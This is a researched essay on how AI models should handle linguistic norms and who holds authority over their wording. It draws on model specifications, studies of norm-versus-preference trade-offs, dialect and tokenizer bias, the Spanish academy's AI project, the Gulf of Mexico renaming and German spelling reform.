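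OpenAI revised the Model Spec in October 2026. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the versions and finds the ranking essentially unchanged. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most rules remain defaults which users and developers can change. According to *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026), OpenAI dropped most of its detailed style guidance so that style can adapt to people's preferences, and added a default on following relevant social norms. The choice of a word for email could fall under style or social norms, since it is a matter of style between friends but closer to a professional norm in a ministry.

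OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models increasingly need to understand people's intentions, not just interpret their instructions. This could lead a model to decide that a user who typed *mail* would, on reflection, want good official French. The revised text, which Mowshowitz quotes, warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model may point out something the user has overlooked, but it may not act as if the user has already made the decision it predicts.

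Root rules also cover breaking the law, but it seems a stretch to argue, as a strict reader might, that the model must refuse to put *mail* in a decree. The rule against *mail* carries no penalty, and OpenAI says it imposes root rules only where it considers them necessary for the broad range of people who will use the technology.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* defends deference on grounds of autonomy and intellectual freedom. If OpenAI's models obeyed only the instructions that the company considered good for society, OpenAI would be settling moral questions for everyone. Similarly, a developer that gave users no way to avoid *courriel* would be settling a question of French language policy.

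Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) generally favours good judgement over strict rules, but says rules make most sense where mistakes are so serious that the model has to be predictable. This is a useful test for the list of settings. It would justify a strict rule for the name of a drug in a prescription, but not for the word for email in a private message.

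Anthropic also wants its model, Claude, to notice a user's unstated standards and to read requests neither too literally nor too liberally. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want major changes to its content. By the same reasoning, Claude should leave the word *mail* unchanged in such an essay. If Claude disagrees with how a user wants code fixed, it can voice its concerns but should still try to fix the code the user's way.

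Organisations that deploy a model can set stricter rules, but they have to state what those rules cover. *Open Problems With Claude’s Constitution* gives an example in which an organisation tells Claude to speak only in formal English and a user wants French. It advises the organisation to say explicitly if the restriction should hold even when users ask for another language. A ministry that asked for "official French" would need to say whether that includes quotations and informal notes.

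These documents describe intentions. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow its own.

### How models weigh norms against preferences

In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) used a test called PACT (Personal-Preference and Cultural-Norm Trade-off) to see what models do when a cultural norm conflicts with a personal preference. In one example, a guest at a home in Japan wants to keep their shoes on, but custom requires taking them off. The model must either follow the norm or allow the preference. The norms came from two existing datasets, and GPT-4o wrote the conflicting preferences. The researchers varied the country, the age and gender of the two people in each scenario, and which of them wanted to break the norm.

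Of the six main models, Llama 3.1 8B let preferences override the norm most often, followed by GPT-5.4-mini. Mistral 7B almost always followed the norm, even when both people preferred not to. A model that treated vocabulary this way would require *courriel* between two friends who both wanted *mail*. Instruction tuning made Llama and Qwen more permissive, but DeepSeek and Mistral stricter.

The models were also most likely to follow preferences based on taste, style or identity, and least likely to follow those based on habit or convenience. If the same holds for words, they would be more likely to follow a request for *iel* than one for *mail*, which most people use out of habit, even though a private user has the same right to either word.

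The country in the scenario shifted the models' choices by 7.8 percentage points, compared with 1.0 for age and 0.7 for gender. Models were more permissive in Western, English-speaking and Latin American settings, and stricter in much of Asia and the Middle East. They were strictest with people from the country where the scenario took place. A developer should therefore check whether a model lets a visitor depart from a language standard but corrects a local for doing the same.

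Borah and colleagues then asked 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States about 63 scenarios, and collected 4,098 valid judgements. Participants said both what they would do and what would be socially appropriate. The difference between the two answers was modest overall and varied by country. Brazilians and Indians allowed themselves more than they thought was socially appropriate, while Americans and South Africans allowed themselves less.

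As with the models, the country in the scenario was the strongest predictor of whether people followed the norm. People agreed least when judging scenarios set in their own country. Borah and colleagues relate this to research showing that people see more variety within their own group and think about other groups in simpler terms. A model that treats "what the French do" as a single fact may therefore sound reasonable to foreigners but not to French users.

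The models were poor at recognising which scenarios divided people. The best correlation between the models' uncertainty and people's was 0.24, where 1 would be a perfect match. Their strictness also seems to depend on how the question is asked. In the survey questions, Llama chose the norm more often than people did. Mistral, the strictest model in the main test, came closer to the human rate.

PACT is only indirect evidence about language standards. It covers customs, most of which no institution has codified, and it describes them in English. It also offers just two options, so a model can't both respect the user's preference and explain the norm, which is often the best answer to a question about a word.

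### Gendered forms and "correct" language

Users often ask for correct language without saying whose standard they mean. Watson, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Do language models practice what they preach?*, examined how such requests affect gendered words in English, which has no academy. They tested nine models, including versions of GPT-3 and Llama, on job titles such as "congressperson" and on singular "they". For each sentence, they calculated:

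share of neutral form = P(neutral) / [P(neutral) + P(feminine) + P(masculine)]

The researchers compared the probability the model gave each form when the prompt asked for "correct" or "natural" language with the probability it gave when asked to sound progressive or conservative. Suppose the model gives "they" a probability of 10% when asked for "correct" language, 5% when asked to sound conservative and 40% when asked to sound progressive. The "correct" probability is 5 points from the conservative one and 30 from the progressive one, which counts as a conservative leaning.

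For singular "they", requests for correct or natural language produced results closest to those of the conservative prompts. Results for job titles were mixed, possibly because neutral titles are better established. When the prompts named attitudes instead of political groups, such as using "inclusive" language or language in line with "traditional values", the results leaned conservative in almost every comparison. This is partly due to the design, because asking for inclusive language is nearly the same as asking for neutral forms, which raises their share and leaves the results for "correct" language closer to those for "traditional values". The design doesn't as easily explain the result for "they" when the prompts used political labels.

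In a second experiment, models used gender-neutral forms more often when the prompt drew more attention to the choice of words. A model could therefore recommend "congressperson" when a user asks which word to use, then write "congressman" in the next letter it drafts.

These models are old, and current ones may behave differently. PACT's 2026 results suggest that newer models fairly readily defer to preferences about identity, but PACT did not test pronouns. In French, at least, a user can avoid the vagueness of "correct" by naming a source, such as the Académie.

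### Speakers of non-standard varieties

A model's tendency towards the standard causes some people much bigger problems than an unwanted *courriel*. *Versteasch du mi?* (Platzgummer, McCrae and Ahmadi, 2026) discusses South Tyrolean German, the main everyday language of about 300,000 people in northern Italy, who also use it in informal writing. When a model can't process a variety like this, its speakers have to switch to a standard language or do without the model.

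Some of the exclusion comes from the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens before the model reads it. Its vocabulary consists of letter sequences that are frequent in its training text, so it splits rare words into more pieces. In one widely used model, the English word "tokenization" is two tokens, while its Irish equivalent, *ionchomharthú*, is five. A dialect word can take five or six tokens where English needs one. Many providers charge by the token, so dialect speakers pay more for the same content, and they also reach the model's input limit sooner. Platzgummer and colleagues cite research finding that most languages cost two to three times as much as English. That figure is for whole languages, and the extra cost for a particular dialect could be higher or lower.

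A developer who adopts the user's-variety rule therefore also needs text in that variety and a way to test the results. Otherwise, the novelist may get a caricature of South Tyrolean speech.

There may also be no single standard to apply. More than 40 million people across several states speak varieties of Kurdish, which are spelled in several ways. Central and Northern Kurdish have modest digital resources, but other varieties, such as Zazaki, have almost none. Choosing one variety as the standard for all Kurdish users would raise the question of whose authority counts, even before any user asked for an exception.

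Platzgummer and colleagues describe how standardisation makes some forms of a language legitimate in public and leaves others acceptable only in private. Listing the settings where the standard is compulsory can reinforce that division. The best defence of such a list is that a public notice has to reach people who don't speak the local dialect. That justifies a standard version of the notice, but it doesn't justify refusing to answer a resident's question in dialect.

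Understanding a variety is also a separate task from writing in it. Some African American Language speakers rated a chatbot less trustworthy when it used their variety, so a model shouldn't assume that everyone who writes in dialect wants a reply in it. The model should understand the message either way, because much of the exclusion occurs when models fail to understand dialect.

### Firmness and deference

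The best argument for a model keeping to the standard is that other people often depend on the user's choice. If one department writes *courriel* and another *mail*, a search for either word will miss documents. Learners also need the model to be firm, because they can't reject a mistake they don't recognise. Where the law requires an official term, a model that follows the user's habit without saying so may leave the user with a tender to correct.

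The best argument for deferring to the user is that most choices of wording affect only the writer and a few readers, and institutions usually leave those choices to the writer. A widely used assistant with a fixed standard would edit even private letters, which a language academy can't do by publishing recommendations, and dialect speakers would lose the most.

These arguments mostly apply to different settings, so a developer can largely satisfy both. The model can choose its default by setting, using the official form in a tender and ordinary usage in a message to a friend. An explicit request should override that default, unless an organisation responsible for the text, such as a ministry or school, has fixed the wording. For safety-critical names, the model can often give both the familiar and the official form, as in "HER2 (ERBB2)" in a letter to a patient.

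Organisations that set a standard for wording still have to allow exceptions. A school might reasonably require its writing assistant to apply standard spelling. If a pupil writes a story in which a grandmother speaks dialect, the assistant should correct the narration and leave the grandmother's speech alone.

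## Whose authority should govern model outputs

A ministry or school can choose the standard for its writing assistant because it is responsible for what its staff or pupils write. The developer of a general chatbot has to decide which official body to follow, if any, and these bodies sometimes contradict each other.

### Four grounds of authority

A body can claim authority over wording on at least four grounds:

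- Law: a statute or decree gives it the power to decide, as a decree does for the French terminology commission and the documents of state services.
- Expertise: it knows more than the people it guides. Gene curators can tell from a sequence whether two laboratories have named the same gene, and most doctors can't.
- Coordination: people need to use the same form, so somebody has to pick one, even if any form would do.
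- Acceptance: the people who live with its decisions think it is entitled to make them. Most Quebecers in the 2004 survey, for instance, thought it was the language office's job to settle which of several competing words is preferable.

A body may have one ground for authority without the others. The French commission had the legal power to make *console de visualisation* the official term for a computer display, but the term did not coordinate usage among the companies whose websites Saint searched.

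A developer can have power over model outputs without any of these grounds for authority. If it changes its model's default word for email, it changes what millions of people read, whether or not anyone has reason to accept its choice.

### Raz's test

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz proposed a test for legitimate authority that he called the normal justification thesis. People have reasons to act in certain ways, whatever an authority tells them. Under Raz's test, a body normally has authority over someone if that person would follow those reasons better by treating its instructions as binding than by judging for themselves.

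Suppose a new translator of hospital leaflets has to choose terms that patients will understand. She gets 70 terms in 100 right using her own judgement but would get 90 right by following a terminology board's list, so the board passes Raz's test for her. A nurse who has talked to patients for twenty years might get 95 right without the list, so the board fails the test for the nurse. Raz accepts this kind of result, giving the example of an expert pharmacologist who may not be subject to the government's authority on drug safety, even if most people are.

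Raz also holds that an authority's instruction should replace some of a person's own reasons, not just add to them. If the translator follows the list only when she already agrees with it, she will keep making her old mistakes. Raz later added the condition that, on the matter in question, deciding well must be more important than deciding for oneself. A private letter and the name a person goes by probably don't meet that condition.

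Language academies pass Raz's test most easily for learners, who can't yet judge a spelling for themselves, and for anyone whose readers will check the text against the official rules. They pass less often for experienced writers who know their readers. For example, a novelist who wants a character to sound like a Lyon teenager would do worse by following the official list than by using their own judgment.

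An AI company can also pass the test. A Polish engineer writing to a French client will usually do better with a chatbot's French than with her own. A company may have commercial motives and still pass, because the test depends on whether users do better. But those motives are a reason to check, especially where a company gains from a choice that doesn't help the user, such as using the same word for every French-speaking country because that is cheaper to maintain. Passing the test for the engineer also doesn't give the company authority over a Quebec notary, who is more reliable on local usage than the model.

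### Hart's rule of recognition

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart asked how a community can tell which rules are its rules. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he imagines a society that has rules of conduct but no agreed way to settle doubts about them. This society lacks a rule of recognition, which sets out the features that make something a valid rule. The simplest version is an authoritative list, perhaps carved on a public monument. In Britain, the rule of recognition is that what the monarch in Parliament enacts counts as law.

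A rule of recognition exists only because people use it. Officials have to treat it as a shared standard and criticise departures from it, which separates a rule from a habit. Many people may go to the cinema every Saturday, for example, but nobody criticises someone who stays at home.

If teachers, exam markers and copy editors settle spelling disputes by checking the academy's guide, they have a rule of recognition for correct spelling. Friends who text each other may have none, or may recognise different sources, such as a popular dictionary. Researchers could study this by recording which source people cite when they correct someone's spelling.

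An AI company can have an internal rule like Hart's rule of recognition. If OpenAI's staff treat the company's Model Spec as the standard for judging a model's behaviour, and use its ranking of instructions to settle conflicts, the document works much like Hart's authoritative list. Users don't need to accept it or know it exists. Hart thought a legal system could exist when only its officials accepted the rule of recognition, provided that everyone else generally obeyed, though he warned that such a society might be "sheeplike" and that the sheep might end in the slaughterhouse.

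Hart's account helps a developer find out which norms a community recognises, and Raz's test is for judging whether anyone has good reason to follow them. A company's published rules can meet Hart's conditions inside the company and still fail Raz's test for many of its users.

### The Spanish academy's project for AI

The Real Academia Española (RAE), founded in 1713, has tried to extend its authority from people to machines. In November 2019, at a congress of the Spanish-language academies in Seville, it presented the project Lengua Española e Inteligencia Artificial (LEIA, "Spanish language and artificial intelligence"). The project aimed to look after the use of Spanish in the digital world and to use AI to build tools that help people write it correctly (esmartcity.es, 2019).

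The Spanish telecommunications company Telefónica gave the project its initial support, according to *Project on Spanish Language and AI* (2025), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies. Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Twitter and Facebook also became partners. In 2019, Google and other companies promised to follow the academy's criteria for good Spanish "as far as possible" in their products, according to RAE's *La Real Academia Española y Google presentan los resultados de su colaboración* (2023).

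The Spanish state joined the Royal Spanish Academy in a formal agreement in March 2022. According to the government's announcement, La Moncloa's *The Government of Spain and the Royal Spanish Academy join forces* (2022), the main objective was to ensure "that machines speak correct Spanish". The government also promised a digital seal with which the academy would certify that a product used Spanish properly.

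In July 2022, the royal decree *Real Decreto 632/2022, de 26 de julio* (BOE, 2022) set the terms of a five-million-euro grant from Spain's post-pandemic recovery plan. The government awarded the grant that December. In the decree, it argues that developers have far fewer language resources for Spanish than for English. It also wants technology companies to use language "aligned with" the academy's indications, so that future generations don't learn bad Spanish from machines. The academy must release the training texts, source code and other results free of charge for any use, including commercial use, and it owns them jointly with the state.

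The first visible results came in December 2023, when Google Search began showing definitions from the academy's dictionary to anyone in the world who looked up a Spanish word. Google also added the dictionary's word list to Gboard, its keyboard for Android phones, and reported better corrections and smoother switching between Spanish and English. These changes affect what people look up and type, but they don't determine which words a chatbot generates.

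In the next phase, RAE (2024) promised free and open tools and more attention to regional varieties. The state extended the deadline for the work to June 2025. That November, the academy presented five tools, which Lorenci (2025), in *The RAE Advances on the Shoulders of the Giant of Artificial Intelligence*, describes:

| Planned | What the academy presented in November 2025 |
|---|---|
| Observatory of new words | Scans a million expressions a day for words missing from the dictionary, such as *youtuber* and *juernes* (a Thursday that feels like a Friday) |
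| Language checker | Finds errors and suggests corrections with links to the academy's rules, but never changes the text itself |
| Automatic answers | Sorts questions from the public by type; linguists answer those it can't settle |
| Collection of regional varieties | Asks speakers about their usage through games; the academy tried it with 1,500 schoolchildren |
| Digitised archive | Contains the index cards that record the first documented use of each word |
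| Seal for AI products | Not among the five tools |

The academy's staff were already using the tools. The public would get them "soon", but the academy gave no date. The seal is also missing from the list of deliverables in BOE's *Resolución de 12 de abril de 2025, de la Subsecretaría* (2025), which extended the agreement. The seal would have given the academy more direct influence over AI companies than anything else in the original plan, because companies might have changed their models to earn it.

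The academy's best-known norm still comes from its dictionary. The academy presented the 24th edition, with about 5,000 additions and changes, in October 2026. The headline of El Espectador's *La RAE presenta una nueva edición del diccionario* (2026) called it more pan-Hispanic and "without AI", although the academy's director had said a year earlier that the academy couldn't conceive of its work without AI.

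### The academy's case

The academy claims authority on all four grounds. Its statutes, approved by royal decree in 1993, task it with preserving the essential unity of Spanish and setting criteria for correctness. Its linguists have the expertise, and its main arguments for LEIA concern coordination and acceptance.

An article in Telos, the magazine of Telefónica's foundation, argues for coordination on the grounds that Alexa, Siri and Cortana share no linguistic criteria when they speak Spanish, and neither do automatic correctors. It says each company sets its own criteria to serve its business model. If three assistants chose independently between two acceptable forms, each with a 60% chance of picking the first, all three would agree in only 28% of cases (0.6³ + 0.4³).

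The academy's director, Santiago Muñoz Machado, fears that such choices could produce "digital dialects" and endanger the unity of a language with 590 million users. He also links clear language to rights, since people who can't understand information can't exercise their other rights. For him this includes adapting AI to the vocabulary and pronunciation of Latin America, so he presents unity and diversity as compatible.

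On acceptance, he argues that people have followed the academy's rules for three centuries even though it can't punish anyone. In his view, they follow it because of its prestige, and society itself disapproves of incorrect language. This resembles Hart's account, in which a rule exists because people use it and criticise those who don't. But speakers who accept the academy's dictionary as a reference for their own writing may not want the academy to certify every chatbot, and they have had little chance to say whether they do.

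### The criticism of LEIA

Iglesias Sánchez (2025), in *Regulación del español en la inteligencia artificial*, argues that LEIA breaks with the academies' motto of "unity in diversity". Spanish is pluricentric, meaning it has several recognised standards. In her view, the project replaces this diversity with a simplified, standardised Spanish that companies can use everywhere. She thinks the "supposed" risk of fragmentation serves to justify standardisation whose benefits are mainly economic.

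She also objects to who runs the project. The RAE runs LEIA from Madrid, with the other academies' support. More than 30% of the word forms in the academy's main collection of contemporary Spanish come from texts produced in Spain, which has fewer than a tenth of the world's Spanish speakers. Training a model on that collection would give Spain's usage disproportionate weight. Coverage of Latin American varieties would depend partly on speakers volunteering to contribute through the collection tool.

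The evidence for simplification is weaker. Iglesias Sánchez wrote before the academy presented its five tools, and she acknowledges that nobody could yet say exactly which variety the machines would use. The keyboard may have had the opposite effect. Muñoz Machado complained that some autocorrect programs rejected words from the academy's dictionary, most of them Latin American. Adding the word list to Gboard should reduce that problem and widen the choice of vocabulary, even if an institution in Madrid leads the work on the list.

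Another criticism is that power over language is passing from public bodies to companies. Iglesias Sánchez describes the academy's technology partners as new agents of the norm. The terms of the partnership support her view. The state paid for the work and the academy supplied the dictionary, but Google promised to follow the academy's criteria only "as far as possible", which leaves Google to judge what is possible. Muñoz Machado expects the market to help because he thinks buyers won't accept products with poor Spanish. Buyers would probably notice broken grammar but may miss a gradual drift towards one country's vocabulary.

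The academy could reply that companies already had this power and that LEIA at least gives a public-interest body some influence over them. That is a good reason to negotiate with the companies, but it doesn't make the negotiated standard legitimate for a speaker in Bogotá or Lima. The case for its legitimacy would be stronger if the academies of Latin America took part as equals in choosing what the models learn.

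### When official bodies disagree

Conflicts between official bodies are often less serious than they look, because each body claims authority over a different group. For a delivery-only restaurant, France requires the term *traiteur tout en ligne* in its state documents, while Quebec's term, *cuisine fantôme*, is meant for Quebec. When a document's destination is known, a model can follow the body responsible there.

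The difficult cases are texts for both France and Quebec, such as a joint announcement or a website for all French speakers. The writer can use a term that both bodies accept if there is one, but the French and Quebec lists have no term in common for most of the concepts they share. The writer then has to choose one body's term or give both. A chatbot that doesn't know where the reader is has to make the same choice for each of these concepts.

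The Spanish-language academies resolve conflicts over correct usage by preparing a dictionary together. According to El Nuevo Día's *El nuevo diccionario de la RAE incorpora cerca de 5,000 novedades* (2026), 23 academies worked on the latest edition, which covers more of the Spanish of the Americas. A joint dictionary can record that people say *ordenador* for a computer in Spain and *computadora* in Mexico, without treating either as an error. But it doesn't tell a developer which word to use when someone has selected "Spanish" without naming a country, so the developer has to choose.

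The need for coordination also depends on comprehension. Most Spanish speakers will understand both words for a computer, so the need there is modest. It is greater for a contract term, where two words might suggest two different things, or for a label that people have to search for.

### The Gulf of Mexico

Place names are a harder test, because two states can claim the same place. On 20 January 2025, President Donald Trump ordered the US government to use the name "Gulf of America" for the Gulf of Mexico. The order described the area as the part of the Gulf over the US continental shelf, up to the maritime boundary with Mexico and Cuba. The federal names database adopted the change and federal agencies began to use it, but Mexico kept the old name.

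In February 2025, Google Maps began showing "Gulf of America" to people in the United States and "Gulf of Mexico" to people in Mexico. People elsewhere saw the older name followed by the new one in brackets. Google said it follows official government sources and shows users their local official name when countries disagree. Apple Maps also adopted the new name for US users.

Google's policy defers to law and uses location to decide which country's law applies. The policy avoids openly taking sides, but Mexico objected to how Google applied it. President Claudia Sheinbaum announced in May 2025 that Mexico had sued Google. Her government argued that the United States could rename only the area over its own continental shelf, but Google had applied the new name to the whole gulf for US users. A company that defers to a state can therefore still apply that state's decision beyond its scope.

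The Associated Press, a news agency whose stylebook many American newspapers follow, instead kept "Gulf of Mexico" and acknowledged the new name, because its readers around the world need to recognise the place. The same order restored the name Mount McKinley to Denali, in Alaska, and the agency accepted that change because the mountain lies entirely within the United States. The White House then restricted the agency's access to some presidential events over its use of "Gulf of Mexico". A developer that follows a professional standard against a government's wishes could face similar pressure.

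Chatbots can't simply copy the maps' solution of switching a label for each country, because they generate the name as part of a sentence and may not know where the reader is. Most text about the gulf predates the order, so pretraining should make the older name much more likely unless the developer intervenes. If the developer switches names by location, colleagues in Houston and Veracruz who ask the same question will get different names and may not realise it.

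The purpose of the text is a better guide than location. A US federal agency's report should use "Gulf of America", because federal writers have a duty to do so. An international shipping guide needs a name that sailors from many countries recognise, which favours "Gulf of Mexico", perhaps with the US name in brackets. If somebody asks for the official name, the model should ask which government they mean or say which government's name it is giving.

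### English, which has no academy

English is an example of a language that no academy regulates. *Which English Do LLMs Prefer?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) compares American and British English at three stages of a model's development: the training text, the tokenizer and the answers.

Researchers collected 1,813 pairs of American and British variants, such as "color" and "colour" or "vacation" and "holiday", and counted them in six large collections of training text. The American share of spellings ranged from 73% in Wikipedia to 87% in a collection of books. For vocabulary, it ranged from 61% to 75%.

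Whether this is unfair depends on which people are counted. The United States has about five times as many people as Britain, so a collection that gave every resident of the two countries equal weight would be about 83% American. By that measure, most of the collections slightly favour British spelling. But Nayeem and Rafiei point out that British English also remains the standard in the schools, courts and governments of many former colonies, including Nigeria and much of South Asia. If users of British English in those countries are counted too, the American share looks far too high.

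British forms also take more tokens. GPT-4o's tokenizer used an average of 2.57 tokens for a British vocabulary variant, 16% more than the 2.21 it used for the American equivalent. The tokenizer of StableLM 2, a model from a British company, had exactly the same averages as GPT-4's, probably because the company had reused an existing tokenizer. A developer can inherit another country's norm this way without deciding to adopt it.

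To classify whole answers, the researchers looked up phrases of two to five words in American and British books. Each phrase counts towards the variety in which it is more common, and counts for more when the difference is large:

contribution = |log₂(A / B)| × |A − B| / (A + B)

Here A and B are the phrase's frequencies in American and British books. Suppose an answer contains one phrase that is four times as common in American books and another that is eight times as common in British ones. The first adds 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 to the American total, and the second adds 3 × 0.78 = 2.3 to the British total. The American share is 1.2 / 3.5, or 34%, so the answer counts as British. The full method also gives extra weight to phrases that contain one of the 1,813 pairs.

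The researchers then put general questions to ten models, asking for an answer either in "English" or in "British English". The table shows the share of answers to formal questions that counted as American:

| Model | "English" | "British English" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 76% | 51% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76% | 42% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 75% | 42% |
| StableLM 2 | 74% | 70% |

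On informal questions, the request for British English worked better for most models, and Llama 3.3's American share fell to 30%.

An answer with British spelling throughout could still count as American if its phrases were more common in American books, so the 45% figure for GPT-4o doesn't measure how often it used American spelling in answers that were supposed to be British. The models are also old, and newer ones may follow the request more closely. The default is the more important result. When users asked only for "English", every model leaned American, including those from Britain, France, Italy, China and the United Arab Emirates.

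This default spelling is closer to what Hart calls a habit than to a rule, because a model can keep writing "color" even if nobody regards "colour" as a mistake. A teacher in Lagos who wants "colour" can complain only to the developer.

The English results also bear on the Spanish academy's fear of digital dialects. English has no academy, yet the models all moved towards the variety that dominates the training text instead of splitting the language into competing machine dialects. If Spanish behaves similarly, the greater risk is that one regional variety spreads into everyone's writing, and an academy whose own texts overrepresent Spain could make that worse.

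### Where each claim is strongest

The main candidates for authority over a model's wording have different strengths:

| Candidate | Law | Expertise | Coordination | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | Strong for its own documents | Mostly borrowed from advisers | Strong where it can require one form | Varies with the government and the issue |
| Academy or terminology board | Only what the state grants | Strong on language, weaker in technical fields | Strong if people consult it | Often strong for spelling, weaker for new words |
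| Profession | Usually little | Strongest in its own field | Strong among members | Strong among members, weaker outside |
| Speakers' community | None as a group | Knows what sounds natural | Works slowly, through usage | Strongest for everyday words |
| Developer | Controls its product, not its users' writing | Knows the model, often not local usage | Can spread one form very quickly | Weak, since using a product isn't agreeing with its norms |
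| User | Usually free to choose their own words | Knows the purpose and the reader | Little beyond their own text | Needs only their own agreement |

A state has the best claim to authority over its own documents and a good claim over the names of places wholly within its borders. Its claim is weaker when it names something it shares with a neighbour or chooses words for private people.

Language academies have the best claim to govern a model's output when the user asks what is correct or will face an examiner who uses the academy's rules. For technical names, the relevant profession usually has a better claim, because a wrong name can lead a researcher to the wrong gene and members of the profession are most likely to notice the error.

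Authority over everyday vocabulary belongs mainly to the community of speakers, but that community has no office that can answer a developer's questions. Developers can instead count usage in texts, but the counts reflect whoever wrote those texts. They can also survey speakers, and the Spanish academy's tool for collecting regional usage could be valuable for this if enough people in each country took part.

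Users have the best claim to authority over their own texts, subject to the duties that come with a job or a legal document. They know whether the reader is a friend or a procurement officer, and the right word often depends on that.

The developer has the weakest claim to decide what good Spanish or English is, but it still has to decide whom to follow. It must choose a default for users who don't specify a country, and choose what to do when authorities in Washington and Mexico City disagree. It could make these choices easier to contest by publishing its source for each language setting. The entry for Mexican Spanish might name the academies' joint dictionary and state that the model defaults to the forms that dictionary marks as Mexican. A user who objected to a word could then tell whether to complain to the academies or to the developer.

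## How codified norms change and how models respond

On 1 July 2024, *Tunfisch* stopped being an official German spelling of the word for tuna, leaving only *Thunfisch*. A developer whose assistant follows the official German word list had to notice the change and get the model to follow it. If assistants write much of the text that norm-setting bodies study, the models' usage may in turn affect the next revision.

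### How a revision works

Revisions of German spelling usually begin with counts by the Council for German Orthography, which now draw on more than 14 billion words, according to its press release *Amtliche deutsche Rechtschreibung* (2024). All the state authorities involved must then approve the council's proposals. In *Der neue Rechtschreibduden 2024 und die Öffentlichkeit* (Kunkel-Razum, 2026), a former head of the Duden dictionary's editorial team explains that one vote against would send the whole package back to the council.

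The council submitted its proposals for the latest revision at the end of 2023, and the last authorities agreed in June 2024. The rules took effect that July, with transition periods that each state arranged, but did not take effect in Austria until 2025. Minor changes to the word list can happen faster, because the authorities have let the council make them by itself since 2011.

When the council permits two spellings, like *Biografie* and *Biographie*, both always have equal standing, according to its web page *Grundlagen der deutschen Rechtschreibung*. In 2024 it withdrew 23 such variants, including *Jogurt* and *Spagetti*, and added three foreign ones, *Couvert*, *Façon* and *Portrait*. The council's summary of the changes, *Aktualisiertes Amtliches Regelwerk der deutschen Rechtschreibung 2024* (2024), explains that codification follows usage.

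The Council for German Orthography made the comma before certain infinitive phrases compulsory again because it had found more mistakes where the comma was optional. As Pabst (2026) notes in *Anpassungen im Regelwerk der deutschen Rechtschreibung*, a guide for Austrian schools, this returns to the rule from before the 1996 reform.

### German spelling, 1996 to 2006

Representatives of eight countries signed the German spelling reform in July 1996. That October, writers including Günter Grass and Martin Walser signed a protest against it, and the magazine *Der Spiegel* ran a cover story calling the reform nonsense. Parents challenged it in court, and in July 1998 Germany's Constitutional Court held that the federal states could decide which spelling schools teach. The new rules took effect on 1 August.

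The EDK, the conference of Swiss cantonal education ministers, gave schools a seven-year transition in which they would teach only the new spellings but tolerate the old ones. *Die Rechtschreibreform kommt!* (1996) explains that Switzerland used a single cut-off date for new statutes because mixing old and new spelling within one law seemed a poor solution.

Most newspapers switched to the new spelling in August 1999, but the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* went back to the old one a year later. In August 2004, the publishers of *Der Spiegel* and *Bild* announced that they would also go back. Axel Springer, which publishes *Bild*, had 22.7% of the daily newspaper market, according to the council's timeline, *Zeitleiste zur Reformgeschichte*. By then, pupils could read a different spelling in the newspaper from the one they were learning at school.

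The education ministers had already decided in June 2004 to replace the commission in charge of the reform with a council that included critics. The council revised the most disputed parts: which words to join, where to put commas, how to divide words at the end of a line and what to capitalise. The revised rules took effect on 1 August 2006. Springer adopted them, and the *Frankfurter Allgemeine* followed in January 2007.

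The authorities withdrew part of the reform, and the newspapers accepted the rest. Schools had to teach two versions of the new rules within ten years. Some critics never accepted the compromise. In *Zurück an den Start!* (2024), the Swiss group Schweizer Orthographische Konferenz still calls the reform beyond repair.

### The accent in "sólo"

The Spanish word *solo* can mean "alone" or "only", so *trabajo solo los lunes* could mean "I work alone on Mondays" or "I work only on Mondays". Writers traditionally put an accent on the word when it meant "only". In 1999 the Royal Spanish Academy let them drop the accent if they saw no risk of ambiguity. In 2010 it published a spelling guide with the other Spanish-language academies that let writers omit the accent even in ambiguous sentences.

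Renau, Nazar and Díaz (2022) point out in *La Ortografía de la lengua española (2010) y su impacto* that the 2010 spelling guide said writers "could" leave out the accent on words such as *solo*, so using it was still allowed, although many people took this as a ban. They searched ten newspapers in five countries for *solo* and three pronouns affected by the same rule. The share of these words written without an accent rose from 48% in 2010 to 59% in 2019.

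The trend is more credible than the percentages. Some of the unaccented results were other words, such as *este* meaning "east". The search also returned at most 100 results for each spelling, newspaper and year. If both spellings of a word reached that limit, the study would record them as equally common, even if one was used ten times as often. In 2019 the searches for this group returned 6,157 of a possible 8,000 results, so many searches probably reached the limit. The limit very likely affects the results for words this common, although Renau and colleagues think it does not affect their results.

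In March 2023 the academy agreed on a new wording for its dictionary of usage questions, under which writers may use the accent on *solo* where they see a risk of ambiguity and must omit it elsewhere. OnCuba News' *Regresa la tilde al adverbio solo* reported that the academy had given in to its critics and restored the accent, but also quoted the new entry, which advises against the accent even in ambiguous sentences. Diario La Región's *La RAE cerró el debate del acento en solo* (2023) reported that, after a week of argument, the academy's director admitted it had announced the decision too hastily and said there were no winners or losers.

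The academy yielded to writers who wanted to keep the accent by letting them judge whether a sentence is ambiguous. But if Renau and colleagues read the 2010 guide correctly, the new wording is stricter, because it forbids the accent in unambiguous sentences. A model that learned the rule from headlines could easily conclude that it had been loosened.

### Gene symbols that turned into dates

Microsoft Excel could change the gene symbol SEPT1 into the date September 1 when a researcher typed it. Vice's *Scientists Rename Human Genes So Microsoft Excel Spreadsheets Don't Get Confused* reports that a 2016 study examined the gene data published with 3,597 papers and found that Excel errors had affected about a fifth of the papers.

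The HUGO Gene Nomenclature Committee (HGNC) had known about the problem for years. According to its *Summer newsletter 2020* (2020), it first tried to teach researchers to change Excel's settings, but realised that it could never reach everyone who lists genes in a spreadsheet. It then asked the people who published on these genes whether they would accept new symbols. The answers were mixed, and the committee needed several rounds of consultation. During 2019 it changed SEPT1 to SEPTIN1, MARCH1 to MARCHF1 and DEC1 to DELEC1, along with other affected symbols. It announced the changes in August 2020 with new guidelines. The Progress Educational Trust counted 27 renamed genes.

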